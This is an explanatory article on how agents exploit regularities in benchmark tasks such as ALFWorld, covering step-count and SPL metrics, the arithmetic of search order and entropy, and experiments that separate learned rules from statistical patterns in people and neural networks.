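# How Language Models Exploit Patterns in a Task, and What This Means for Benchmarks

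## What a pattern in a task is, and how the length of an interaction is measured

A language model can take actions as well as answer questions. When connected to a simulated house, a website or a text game, it reads a description of its situation, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Researchers call a model used this way an agent. They test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, and score each agent by how many tasks it finishes and sometimes by how many actions it needs. In many benchmarks, similar rooms recur, objects lie in similar places, and the same commands work every time. An agent that has learned these patterns finishes sooner, but nobody can tell from its score alone how much of its speed came from the patterns and how much from understanding the task.

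*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of text-based household games. In one of them, the agent must clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. The opening text lists the furniture, but no bowl is in sight, and the agent learns what a cabinet holds only by walking up to it and opening it. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a run of this game played by a script, with no language model involved. The script had a table of where bowls had been in the training games. It skipped the fridge, went straight to cabinets 6, 5 and 4, found a bowl in the last of these, and finished the task in ten steps.

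An episode is one complete attempt, from the first description to the bowl in its cabinet. Each action is one step, and an episode ends in failure if it reaches the step limit (50 in Chen and Chen's tests). An instance is one concrete version of the task, with its own objects, goal and layout, which is where the things that matter to the task are. *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers* (Micheli and Fleuret, 2021) specifies an ALFWorld instance by the type of task, the object, the place where the object must end up and the room, such as heating an egg and putting it on the countertop in kitchen 12.

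The paper also includes an episode that shows how steps add up. The agent had to rinse an egg and put it in the microwave, which took eight steps. It first went to the sink, where it saw a butter knife, a potato, a spoon and a tomato. It then went to the garbage can, found an egg, took it, returned to the sink, cleaned it, went to the microwave, opened the door and put the egg in. Only the first step was wasted, even though a garbage can is an unlikely second place to look for an egg. The agent may have been lucky, or eggs may have turned up in garbage cans in its training games, but one episode isn't enough to tell which.

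### Where a pattern can sit

A regularity, or pattern, is anything about a set of tasks that makes part of one task predictable from the rest of it or from other tasks. The bowl in the cabinet is a regularity in the layout. Some benchmarks deliberately remove layout regularities. In TEACh, a household benchmark with spoken-style instructions, objects start at random positions, so a potato may be in the garbage bin and a saltshaker in the sink. *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (2025) describes an agent for TEACh that therefore uses only the locations mentioned in the dialogue rather than guessing from common sense.

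Layouts can also change from one instance to the next while the rule behind them stays the same. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains twenty text games with hidden rules, some of them deliberately counterintuitive. In one game, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work does not help. Ten of the games repeat the same instance in every episode. The other ten change what the player sees, such as the characters, objects or layout, but keep the core rule. An agent can get by in a repeated game with a memorised list of moves, but in the other ten only the rule is worth remembering, because the memorised moves no longer work.

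The wording of a task, or its interface, can also contain patterns. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) tests for reliance on the interface by offering the agent every action under two names that do the same thing, the one from its training and a synonym. A steady preference for the old name measures this reliance. A more consequential case is the side channel, a part of the input that reveals what the agent was meant to find by looking. For example, some test set-ups list the actions currently permitted. If the list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4", the agent can tell that cabinet 4 contains a bowl without reading the cabinet's description. In *TALES*, a suite of text-adventure benchmarks, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that one small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 18% on a set of cooking games with a bare prompt and 39% with the list of permitted actions.

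Finally, the regularity can lie in the history of earlier episodes. Suppose a benchmark places its bowls at random but sends the agent back to the same kitchen ten times. General knowledge about bowls doesn't help the agent on the first visit, but by the second it needs only its record of the first. In real homes both general knowledge and history help, because most households keep bowls in cabinets but each has its oddities. *O-STaR* (2026), a search system for home robots, uses both. For each object someone has asked for, the robot keeps a set of weights over possible places. A language model's general knowledge of where people keep things sets the starting weights, and later sightings update them. In the simplest version of such a model, starting weights of 6 for the cabinet, 2 for the drawer and 2 for the shelf give the cabinet a 60% chance. If the robot then sees the bowl in the drawer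 ten times, the drawer's weight rises to 12 out of 20, which gives it a 60% chance.

### When an agent can pick it up

An agent can learn a pattern within a single episode. If it finds plates in the first cabinet and glasses in the second, it has some reason to look for a bowl in the third. The model itself does not change. The earlier observations are in its context window, the text it can read at once. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes methods that use this window as a working memory.

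To learn across episodes, a model needs some way to carry experience over. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of improvement, in which the agent consolidates its adaptations to one task and transfers them to later ones. Li and colleagues found that Kimi K3 improved by 0.3 points on their normalised scale between its early and late episodes when they wiped the record after each episode, and by 16.9 points when they pasted the full history of earlier episodes into the prompt.

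The remaining possibility is that the agent learned the pattern in training, before the test. Micheli and Fleuret trained GPT-2 medium, a small 2019-era model, on 3,553 expert demonstrations, and it then solved 95% of ALFWorld games in rooms it had never seen. It kept no record between test games, so its general knowledge of kitchens was in its weights. Training on ordinary text can have the same effect unintentionally. When Cui and colleagues started GPT-6 Astra on the classic adventure game *Zork I*, the summary of its reasoning at the first step included the words "I know the classic walkthrough". Li and colleagues invented games because an agent that improves at a familiar game may be recalling text from its training rather than learning.

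A ten-step episode looks the same in all these cases. Researchers who built navigating robots had met this problem before language-model agents existed. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) recommended measuring and reporting an agent's prior exposure to the test environment alongside any result. A robot's exposure can be measured in minutes or metres of exploration, but the exposure of a model trained on a large part of the internet is much harder to quantify.

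### Shortcuts and knowledge

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts. It defines them as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions such as the real world. Its toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. It learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes.

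Geirhos and colleagues therefore sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules work only on the training data. Others also pass a test drawn from the same source as the training data, and these include both shortcuts and the solution the designer intended. Only a test that differs systematically from the training data can separate shortcuts from the intended solution, and it must change what the shortcut relies on. ALFWorld's "unseen" games are meant to be such a test. Their rooms are new, but bowls still tend to be in cabinets, so a fixed search order taken from the training games can succeed.

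Whether going straight to the cabinets is a shortcut depends on what the test is for. Shridhar and colleagues say an agent should bring knowledge of where objects usually are to an unfamiliar house. *Break Out the Silverware* (Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman, 2025) makes that knowledge the entire test. Given a photograph of a kitchen and the name of an item, the task is to pick the cabinet or drawer that holds it, and the answers were checked against real homes. Each test photograph shows about 19 containers, so a random guess would be right about 5% of the time, while people are right roughly 30% of the time. Knowing where things are usually kept therefore helps, but it is far from reliable. In TEACh, believing that bowls are usually in cabinets would not help an agent find them.

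Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, studied how researchers decide that a correlation is bad. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link, but very few of the papers they read relied on that definition. Researchers instead asked whether the correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a person would use it, and whether using it does harm. Looking for bowls in cabinets meets all four criteria. If a simulator always put the bowl in the highest-numbered cabinet because of an accident in its code, an agent that exploited this would save just as many steps and could get the same score, but the habit would be useless in a real kitchen. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is desirable is a judgment that depends on the situation, not a fixed statistical property. That seems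 right for agents too, though it leaves open when using a pattern counts as understanding.

### Counting steps

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal within the step limit. A ten-step success and a 49-step success count equally. The mean step count is the average number of steps per episode, and anyone who reports it has to decide how to count failed episodes.

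Anderson and colleagues proposed a measure that combines success and length, called success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. A success along the shortest path scores 1, a success along a path twice that long scores one half, and any failure scores 0. The agent also had to announce that it was done, so that passing the goal by chance would not count.

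Suppose agent A plays three kitchen episodes, each with a limit of 50 steps, and distance is measured in steps. In the first episode, the shortest solution takes 10 steps and A takes 10, so it scores 1. In the second, the shortest takes 8 and A takes 16, so it scores 0.5. In the third, the shortest takes 10, but A reaches the limit without finding the bowl and scores 0. A's SPL is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. Agent B matches A in the first two episodes but finds the third bowl after 40 steps, which adds 10/40 = 0.25. Agent C also matches A in the first two but gives up on the third after 3 steps.

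| | Agent A (searches to the limit) | Agent B (succeeds late) | Agent C (gives up early) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Mean steps, successes only | 13 | 22 | 13 |
| Mean steps, all episodes | 25.3 | 22 | 9.7 |
| Total steps per success | 38 | 22 | 14.5 |
| SPL | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

B is the best of the three, but it looks the slowest when failures are dropped. An average over successes compares agents on different tasks, because an agent that solves more tasks tends to add long, hard ones. A similar effect may explain a result in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of web agents that averages length over successful tasks only. OpenAI's Operator had the highest success rate, 61.3%, but took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference, while other agents stayed near 1.0. The study attributes Operator's long runs to heavy exploration. That is probably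 part of the explanation, but the averages alone don't show how much is due to exploration and how much to a harder set of solved tasks.

If failed runs are included, the mean depends on the step limit, which somebody chose. A's mean of 25.3 would rise to 42 if the limit were 100 and A still failed. With a limit of 30, A and B would both have a mean of 18.7, and B's late success would become a failure. A run that stops at the limit shows only that the agent needed more steps than that, and statisticians call such an observation censored. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, reports that 215 of its 450 route-finding conversations ended at the step limit, and treats the resulting zeros as lower bounds. Agent C has the opposite problem, which *EMPIRIC* (2026), a paper on robot planning, warns about. A failed run can end early, so a low mean alone does not show efficiency.

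Failures can also make one model look slower than another when both work at the same speed. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared three sizes of a web-browsing model in *Fara-1.5*. The larger models succeeded more often and took fewer steps on average, which the researchers interpreted as greater efficiency. But if failed runs are longer than successful ones, as they were for several agents in *An Illusion of Progress?*, the smaller models would average more steps simply because they fail more often. Comparing step counts only on tasks that all three sizes solved would test this.

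Engineers who test optimisation software often use the measure in the fourth row of the table, which they call expected run time. It is the total length of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. *A practical guide to implementing zero-order-hold interplanetary trajectory legs* (2026) uses it for spacecraft routes because it counts failed runs against a method. It still depends on the stopping condition, and nobody can compute it if no run succeeds, as *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) points out. It also suits repeated attempts at one problem better than a mixed set of tasks. It ranks C above B in the table, although C never found the third bowl.

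SPL ranks the three agents sensibly, but it has limitations. An SPL of 0.5 can mean that an agent takes the shortest path in half the episodes and fails the rest, or that it succeeds in every episode with paths twice as long as necessary. The original SPL measures distance, so it doesn't penalize a robot for pausing or turning in place, as *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that scores are not comparable between datasets whose shortest paths differ much in length, because a longer path leaves more room for inefficiency.

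A conversation has no shortest path to compare with, so *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that book car rides, uses the median numbers of messages and database calls that people took to do each task. A successful agent loses a fixed fraction of its score for every message or call beyond those medians. The researchers fitted these penalties to people's judgments of which of two successful conversations was more efficient, and the penalty for an extra message came out at about twice that for an extra call. On new tasks, the resulting score predicted people's choices 90.6% of the time when the conversations differed in messages, but no better than chance when they differed only in calls. Counting steps doesn't distinguish wasted calls from useful ones, such as those an agent makes to check a pickup point before it books.

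The shortest path in SPL also assumes that the bowl's location is already known. An agent that has to search can match that path only by luck or by using information about where bowls tend to be, so part of the gap between a typical score and 1 comes from searching. Anderson and colleagues expected about 0.5 to be a good score in complex places the agent had never seen. A regularity in the layout shortens the search and raises the score, even if the agent perceives its surroundings no better than before.

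## How much a pattern can shorten a search: the arithmetic

A pattern shortens a search more when some places are much more likely than others to hold the object. Suppose a bowl is in one of ten closed kitchen cabinets. The agent opens one cabinet per stop and always notices the bowl if it is there. Washing the bowl and putting it away take the same number of steps whatever the search order, so we only need to compare the number of stops.

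If all ten cabinets are equally likely, every order is as good as any other. The bowl is at the agent's first stop one time in ten, at its second stop one time in ten, and so on, so the expected number of stops is

(1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5

Now suppose the bowl is in cabinet 1 with probability 0.5, in cabinet 2 with probability 0.2 and in cabinet 3 with probability 0.1. The other seven share the remaining 0.2 equally, which gives each a little under 3%. An agent that knows this checks cabinets 1, 2 and 3 and then the rest in any order. Its expected number of stops is

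0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.6

where the 7 is the average of stops four to ten. The pattern saves 2.9 stops, more than half of the search, even though the agent's first guess is wrong half the time.

The agent can get this saving by following a list written before the episode. If cabinet 1 is empty, the probability for cabinet 2 rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and for cabinet 3 from 0.1 to 0.2, but the ranking of the remaining cabinets stays the same, so the list does as well as a fresh calculation at every stop. The best possible search in this kitchen is therefore a routine, a fixed order of actions that needs almost no information from the current episode.

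### Why the likeliest cabinet comes first

An exchange argument proves that no order does better than checking the cabinets from likeliest to least likely. If a cabinet with probability a comes directly before a likelier one with probability b, at stops k and k + 1, the two contribute k × a + (k + 1) × b to the expected number of stops. Swapping them changes their contribution to k × b + (k + 1) × a and leaves the rest of the sum the same, so the total falls by b − a. Every order that doesn't run from likeliest to least likely contains such a pair, so a swap can improve it. For example, checking cabinet 2 before cabinet 1 adds 0.3 to the expected number of stops.

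The argument also works when some cabinets take longer to check. The general rule is to search in order of probability divided by search time, highest first. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, traces this rule to a 1957 exercise by the mathematician Richard Bellman. If cabinet 1 is at the far end of the kitchen and takes four steps to check, while the others take one, its ratio is 0.5 / 4 = 0.125, so cabinet 2, with a ratio of 0.2, should come first.

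If the agent overlooks the bowl half the time when it opens the right door, the best search order changes too. It should look in cabinet 1 twice first, because the second look still has a better chance of finding the bowl (0.125) than a first look in cabinet 2 (0.1). With ten equally likely cabinets, Lidbetter's formula gives 15.5 expected looks, compared with 5.5 for an agent that never overlooks the bowl. An agent that misreads its observations can therefore easily add more looks than a pattern saves.

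In *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) apply the ratio rule to a household robot, but only as a rule of thumb, because the effort of the next look depends on where the robot is standing and one look can cover several surfaces. They tested it in simulated homes where objects moved between visits but kept the same long-run frequencies. With no record of earlier visits, the robot found the object in 25% of trials and had an SPL (a score that combines success with path length) of 0.07. A plain count of past sightings raised these to 44% and 0.33. The researchers' own method, which also allows for how well the robot had seen each surface, reached 59% and 0.38, so most of the gain in SPL came from having any record at all.

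Language-model agents show a similar reduction in search steps. *Align While Search* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared random search in simulated households with search guided by a model's fixed initial beliefs about where things are. With those beliefs, the average fell from 19.8 steps to 14.5. The success rate rose from 75% to 83%, so part of the drop in steps may come from having fewer long failed runs. When the model could revise its beliefs as it searched, the average fell to 11.7 steps, with almost the same success rate. Revising beliefs would not shorten the search in the ten-cabinet kitchen, but it probably helped here because what an agent finds in one place, such as a shelf of plates, can be a clue about the others.

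These calculations assume a searcher that makes good use of what it knows, which models may not do. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models up to GPT-5 a fixed number of queries to find the highest point of a hidden curve with one tall, narrow peak and several lower ones. A script of a few lines, which scattered most of its queries and then searched near the best result, reached 97% of the maximum with 48 queries, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reached 72%. Models tended to settle on a mediocre peak they found early. Newer models may do better, but a slow search doesn't prove that an agent doesn't know the pattern, since it may know the pattern and search badly.

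### What entropy says about the number of stops

Entropy is the usual measure of how uncertain a set of probabilities is. Its formula is H = Σ p × log₂(1/p), and its unit is the bit. Ten equally likely cabinets have an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The uneven probabilities give

0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.2 × 5.13 ≈ 2.32 bits

so the pattern is worth one bit. It is tempting to convert bits directly into stops. Malone and Sullivan, in *Guesswork is not a substitute for Entropy*, describe the common belief that H bits of uncertainty are like 2^H equally likely options, which would take (2^H + 1) / 2 guesses on average. Here 2^H is about 5, so the conversion predicts 3 stops, but the true figure is 2.6. A kitchen with five equally likely cabinets really does need 3 stops, and its entropy is also 2.32 bits. Entropy alone therefore can't determine the number of stops.

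Entropy applies to a different kind of search, in which the searcher can ask whether the bowl is in any of a group of cabinets. An agent that opens one door at a time can't ask such questions. Malone and Sullivan point out that choosing the questions is the same problem as designing an efficient code, and that the average number of questions is close to the entropy, H. With the best series of questions, the average is 3.4 for the ten equally likely cabinets and 2.36 for the cabinets with uneven probabilities.

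For one-at-a-time guessing, entropy does give a minimum. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, proved that when H is at least 2 bits, the expected number of guesses is at least

2^H / 4 + 1

even with the best order. That is 3.5 for the equal cabinets and 2.25 for the uneven ones, somewhat below the true values of 5.5 and 2.6. Olivier Rioul later improved the minimum to 2^H / e + 1/2, where e is about 2.718, in *Variations on a Theme by Massey* (2021). This gives 4.18 and 2.34. According to Tănăsescu, Choudary and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotically Optimal Massey-Like Inequality on Guessing Entropy*, no formula of this form does better when the entropy is large.

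Entropy sets no useful maximum on the expected number of stops. Massey showed this with a family of very lopsided cases. For example, suppose a building has a thousand cabinets, and the bowl is in the first cabinet 99.1% of the time, with the remaining 0.9% shared equally among the other 999. The entropy is only 0.16 bits, yet the expected number of stops is 5.5, the same as for ten equally likely cabinets. The agent nearly always finishes in one stop, but when its first guess is wrong, it needs about 500. An average step count can hide this difference, so a benchmark should also report the spread of step counts.

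### When the pattern breaks

Suppose the agent has learned to check the cabinets in order from 1 to 10, and then the benchmark's designers change where bowls go. If they now place the bowl at random, the old order takes 5.5 stops on average, the same as for an agent that never learned a pattern. If they reverse the probabilities, so that the last cabinet on the agent's list is now the most likely, the expected number of stops is 11 − 2.6 = 8.4. That is 2.9 more than a random search takes, the same number the old order used to save. An agent that isn't sure whether the probabilities are the original ones or the reverse should still use the old order if it thinks the original is more likely.

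An agent can protect itself against the bad case by ignoring the pattern. Lidbetter describes a searcher that imagines the boxes in a circle, starts at a random one and goes round. The search then takes 5.5 stops on average wherever the bowl is, even if an opponent who knows the method chose the place. But when the pattern does hold, the agent loses the whole saving of 2.9 stops.

Bae and colleagues tested a model in a setting where a pattern from its training no longer held. The model had been trained on expert demonstrations, and the test homes had familiar layouts but new object locations. In 84.5% of its searches, the model repeated the order in which it had visited rooms in training, and the researchers attribute most of its failures to this. The 84.5% figure calls for some caution, because if the new locations were random, the old order would be as good as any other. Repeating it does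 harm when the objects follow a new pattern, or when the model ignores clues it sees on the way.

### Ten episodes in the same kitchen

An agent with no record of earlier episodes, and no other knowledge of where the bowl is, makes 10 × 5.5 = 55 stops on average over ten episodes in the ten-cabinet kitchen. If the bowl is in the same cabinet every time, an agent with a record only has to remember that cabinet. It searches in the first episode and goes straight there in the other nine, which takes 5.5 + 9 = 14.5 stops on average.

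Remembering the last place is less useful if somebody picks the bowl's cabinet at random each time, with the uneven probabilities from before. An agent that already knows those probabilities averages 2.6 stops per episode, or 26 over ten episodes. One that has to learn them can keep a frequency table, a count of how often the bowl was in each cabinet, and its search gets closer to the best order as the counts grow. A simpler method is to try the most recent hiding place first, then the next most recent, and so on, which takes about 3.2 stops per episode in the long run.

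Finally, suppose the bowl moves one cabinet along after every episode and returns to cabinet 1 after cabinet 10. Each cabinet holds the bowl exactly a tenth of the time, so knowing the long-run frequencies doesn't shorten the search. An agent that has found the rule needs one stop per episode. If it takes two ordinary searches to notice the rule, the agent averages 5.5 + 5.5 + 8 = 19 stops over ten episodes.

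| Long-run stops per episode | Bowl never moves | Uneven probabilities, new draw each time | Bowl moves one along |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Most recent places first | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| True long-run frequencies | 1 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| The actual rule | 1 | 2.6 | 1 |

The table shows 10 stops for recency because the next cabinet in the cycle is always the one the bowl left longest ago, so an agent that checks the most recent cabinets first reaches it last. An agent that always checks the cabinets with the highest counts first also needs more stops than one with no record. Within each round, the next cabinet is always among those with the lower count, so this agent averages 7.75 stops if it breaks ties at random.

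### Equal scores, different knowledge

With the moving bowl, we can distinguish an agent that uses a frequency table from one that uses a rule, but in many tasks we can't. Suppose an agent has played ten episodes in a kitchen where the bowl was always in cabinet 4, which is also the cabinet nearest the sink, and it now goes straight there. It may have memorised "cabinet 4" and never revise this. It may keep a frequency table, with ten sightings for cabinet 4. Or it may have inferred that bowls are in the cabinet nearest the sink. This is an identification problem, because in all three cases the agent finds the bowl at its first stop every time, and more episodes of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right.

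The table below gives the expected number of stops after various changes. Each agent checks its favourite cabinet first. If that cabinet is wrong and the agent has no further information, it checks the other nine in random order, making an average of 1 + 5 = 6 stops in total.

| | Memorised place | Frequency table | Rule about the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sink and bowl both move to cabinet 7, first visit | 6 | 6 | 1 |
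| Same change, twentieth visit | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the bowl moves to cabinet 7, first visit | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Same change, twentieth visit | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Moving both the sink and the bowl identifies the agent that uses the rule on the first search. Distinguishing the agent that memorised the place from the one that uses the frequency table takes repeated visits, because it takes eleven sightings in cabinet 7 to outweigh the ten in cabinet 4. Moving only the bowl slows all three agents equally at first, so a benchmark that made only this change and tested each agent once could not distinguish them.

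A drop in the score after a change could also mean that the agent can't cope with the new kitchen at all. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses this problem for agents trained to find cheese in a maze. As long as the cheese is in the corner, heading for the corner scores as well as heading for the cheese. The researchers therefore used levels where the cheese was elsewhere, and measured how well the agents reached the corner as well as the cheese. The agents that missed the cheese still reached the corner, so they were competent but pursuing the wrong goal. In the kitchen, the equivalent is to record which cabinet the agent opens first as well as how many it opens.

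Psychologists studying how people learn sequences faced the same problem. In a common experiment, a mark appears in one of four positions and the participant presses the matching button. Participants get faster when the positions follow a repeating sequence, such as 4-2-3-1-3-2-4-3-2-1. But positions 2 and 3 occur three times in this sequence and positions 1 and 4 only twice, so a participant could get faster just by expecting the more common positions. Schwarb and Schumacher (2012), in *Generalized lessons about sequence learning from the study of the serial reaction time task*, describe how Reed and Johnson controlled for this in 1994 by training people on one sequence and then switching them to another with the same frequencies. People did better on the trained sequence, so they had learned something about the order. The same control would work for an agent, using boards or kitchens that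 have the same frequencies but lack the rule.

The explanation can even change during training, as it did in some small neural networks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained networks to predict the next item in sequences of ten possible states, where each state affected which one was likely to follow. When the training data contained only a few different sets of transition probabilities, a network memorised them and learned to recognise which set it was seeing. With many sets, it learned a general method of working out the transitions from the sequence in front of it. With a number in between, it learned the general method first, then gradually switched to memorising. During the switch, its predictions kept improving on the sets it was trained on, while it was losing the ability to handle new ones. Gibson and colleagues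 detected this loss by also testing the network on sequences from sets that were not in the training data.

Even a well-chosen change to a task can distinguish between explanations only if they predict different behaviour after it. If cabinet 4 was also nearest the window, and the sink and window move together, an agent that follows the window will behave like one that follows the sink. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which explanations they want to rule out.

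## Experiments with hidden boards and repeated layouts

People search faster in layouts that repeat, even when nobody tells them about the repetition. Marvin Chun and Yuhong Jiang showed this in *Contextual Cueing* (1998). Their participants searched each screen for one T among rotated Ls and pressed a button to report which way the T was lying. Half of the arrangements appeared many times during the session, and the other half were new. After a few repetitions, people found the T faster in the repeated arrangements, by less than a tenth of a second on average. Most of them didn't realise what they had learned, and when asked to tell repeated arrangements from new ones, they did little better than guessing.

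Chun and Jiang also had to rule out the possibility that people had simply learned to look first where the T appeared most often, ignoring the Ls. They therefore gave the new arrangements their own set of T positions and reused those as often as the positions in the repeated arrangements, so only the surrounding Ls could explain the difference in speed. No rule connected the Ls to the T, so learning one arrangement didn't help with another.

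Real layouts usually follow rules. A hotel corridor repeats the same room, so a guest who has seen one room knows roughly what to expect in the next. In *Cognitive maps are generative programs*, Kryven, Wyeth and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to find the exits of mazes built from a few repeated units. Participants could see the walls, but black tiles covered everything outside their line of sight, and the exit could be under any of them. The researchers chose mazes in which the path with the fewest expected steps did not go unit by unit, or in which going unit by unit was only one of several equally good options. People still tended to go unit by unit across all 20 mazes in the analysis.

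The proposed explanation is that people store such a maze as something like a short computer program that draws one room, then draws it three more times, turning it each time. This would let them plan the search of one room and reuse the plan in the others. To test this, Kryven and colleagues had GPT-4 write short programs that redrew each maze from repeated pieces, and added a planner that worked out the best search of each piece. When the models predicted different next moves, this combined model matched people's choices better than an optimal planner or a planner with a short horizon.

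The evidence for the program is indirect. Someone who cleared the nearest unexplored area before moving on might take many of the same paths, and the comparison didn't test this strategy because it included only the two rival planners. If unit-by-unit search saves mental effort, it should also be more common among people who score low on a test of reflective thinking. This correlation appeared in the pilot experiments but wasn't significant in the main one. Still, using the pattern reduced people's planning but added steps to their searches. Step counts can therefore be a misleading measure of understanding, since a searcher that has noticed the structure of a layout can take longer than one that has not.

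### Uncovering a hidden picture

Neither experiment separates learning a rule from learning the patterns it produces. If the red tiles on a board always form a rectangle, for example, then red tiles also tend to be next to other red tiles, and a player can do fairly well by knowing only that. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) introduces a game designed to tell the two apart.

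The board is a 7 × 7 grid of tiles, which all start covered except for one red tile. Clicking a covered tile shows whether it is red or blue. The player has to uncover every red tile while uncovering as few blue ones as possible, and the game ends when the last red tile is uncovered. The game has eight versions, each with its own rule for placing the red tiles. Four of the rules (copy, symmetry, rectangle and connected) draw on *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about what is hard for simple neural networks to learn. The other four produce trees, pyramids, crosses and zigzags.

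Knowing the rule can save a player many clicks. Suppose the red tiles fill a rectangle three tiles high and four wide, away from the edge of the board, so that fourteen blue tiles border it. A player who knows the rule can uncover tiles along the starting tile's row and column, stopping at the first blue tile in each direction. This uncovers four blue tiles, and the player can then uncover the remaining red tiles without a mistake. A player who knows only that red tiles have red neighbours will probably uncover many more of the fourteen.

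For each rule, Kumar and colleagues also made a set of matched boards. They trained a small network on rule-made boards to predict the colour of one missing tile from the other 48. Then they filled a new board with random colours, covered one tile, used the network to estimate how likely it was to be red, and recoloured it red with that probability. They repeated this step for all 49 tiles, which is called a Gibbs sweep, and ran 20 sweeps to make each matched board. They call these boards metamers, after the term for two lights that contain different wavelengths but look the same.

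A matched board should resemble a rule-made board locally without following the rule. Kumar and colleagues checked this by comparing the number of red tiles, how often neighbouring tiles have the same colour, and how often chains of three do. The two kinds of board did not differ significantly, except that boards for the pyramid and symmetry rules were imperfectly matched on neighbours and chains.

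The researchers recruited 800 people online, 50 for each of the 16 sets of boards. Each person played 24 boards from a single set, with no practice. The agents were small recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, not language models. Each had a core of 120 units. They learned by trial and error, gaining a point for each red tile and losing one for each blue tile, with a bonus of ten for the last red tile. Each agent trained on one set of boards for two million episodes and then played unseen boards of the same kind.

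Some boards are harder than others, so Kumar and colleagues compared every player with a simple routine that clicks at random on covered tiles next to a known red one. They ran this routine 1,000 times on each board. To score a player, they subtracted the routine's average number of uncovered blue tiles from the player's number and divided the result by the routine's standard deviation. Lower scores are better. If the routine uncovers 10 blue tiles on average with a standard deviation of 2, a player who uncovers 6 scores −2.

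| Comparison | All eight rules together | Exceptions and details |
|---|---|---|
| People on rule-made and matched boards | Better on rule-made boards | No significant difference for symmetry |
| Agents on rule-made and matched boards | Better on matched boards | Better on rule-made boards for rectangle and cross |
| People and agents on rule-made boards | People better | No advantage for people on the cross |
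| People and agents on matched boards | No significant difference | Agents better for seven of the eight rules |

The pooled difference between agents and people on matched boards was not significant (p = 0.34), although the paper's introduction describes the agents as significantly better. The difference on rule-made boards is much clearer.

Kumar and colleagues also compared single moves by giving an agent and ten people the same half-finished boards. On a symmetry board, most people clicked a tile that had to be red because its mirror image was red, while the agent tended to click one that had to be blue. On a copy board, all ten people clicked near where the second copy of the shape had to be, and half of them chose a tile that was certain to be red, but the agent clicked elsewhere. The researchers took these boards from the rules on which the agents' two scores differed most, so the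 examples don't show how often such mistakes happen.

Three other kinds of network, each trained for eight million episodes, also did better on the matched boards. One was a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, but it had learned only from boards.

### What a matched control can show

A player that does worse on matched boards probably relies on something the matching process damaged, which may or may not be the rule. A network that predicted every missing tile perfectly would tend to produce boards that follow the rule, so matched boards differ from rule-made ones largely because of the network's mistakes. At 95% accuracy, roughly the low end of what these networks achieved in training, the network would get two or three of the 49 tiles wrong in a sweep, and later predictions would build on those errors. A player that knew only that the red tiles form a single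 connected piece, and nothing about rectangles, might also do worse on the matched boards. The checks on pairs and chains of three might not detect this.

Equal scores on the two kinds of board don't prove that a player ignores the rule, either. People scored about the same on real symmetry boards and their matched versions, yet most of the ten people who saw the half-finished symmetry board chose the tile that symmetry required. Perhaps symmetry becomes useful only late in a game, after a player has found one side of the picture, or perhaps many people never noticed it, and the average score can't distinguish between these explanations.

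Another problem is that neural networks generated the matched boards, and other neural networks then did well on them. The agents may have learned statistics instead of rules, as Kumar and colleagues suggest, or boards made by one network may happen to suit another.

An earlier version of the experiment partly avoids this problem. In Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, the rules produced chains, trees and loops, and 25 people played each kind of board. Some of the matched boards happened to be ones the rules could have produced. People did better on these than on the other matched boards, while the agents showed no significant difference. All the matched boards came from the same network, so people's advantage can't be due to how they were generated. The boards also don't seem to have been simply easier, because then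 the agents should have done better on them too.

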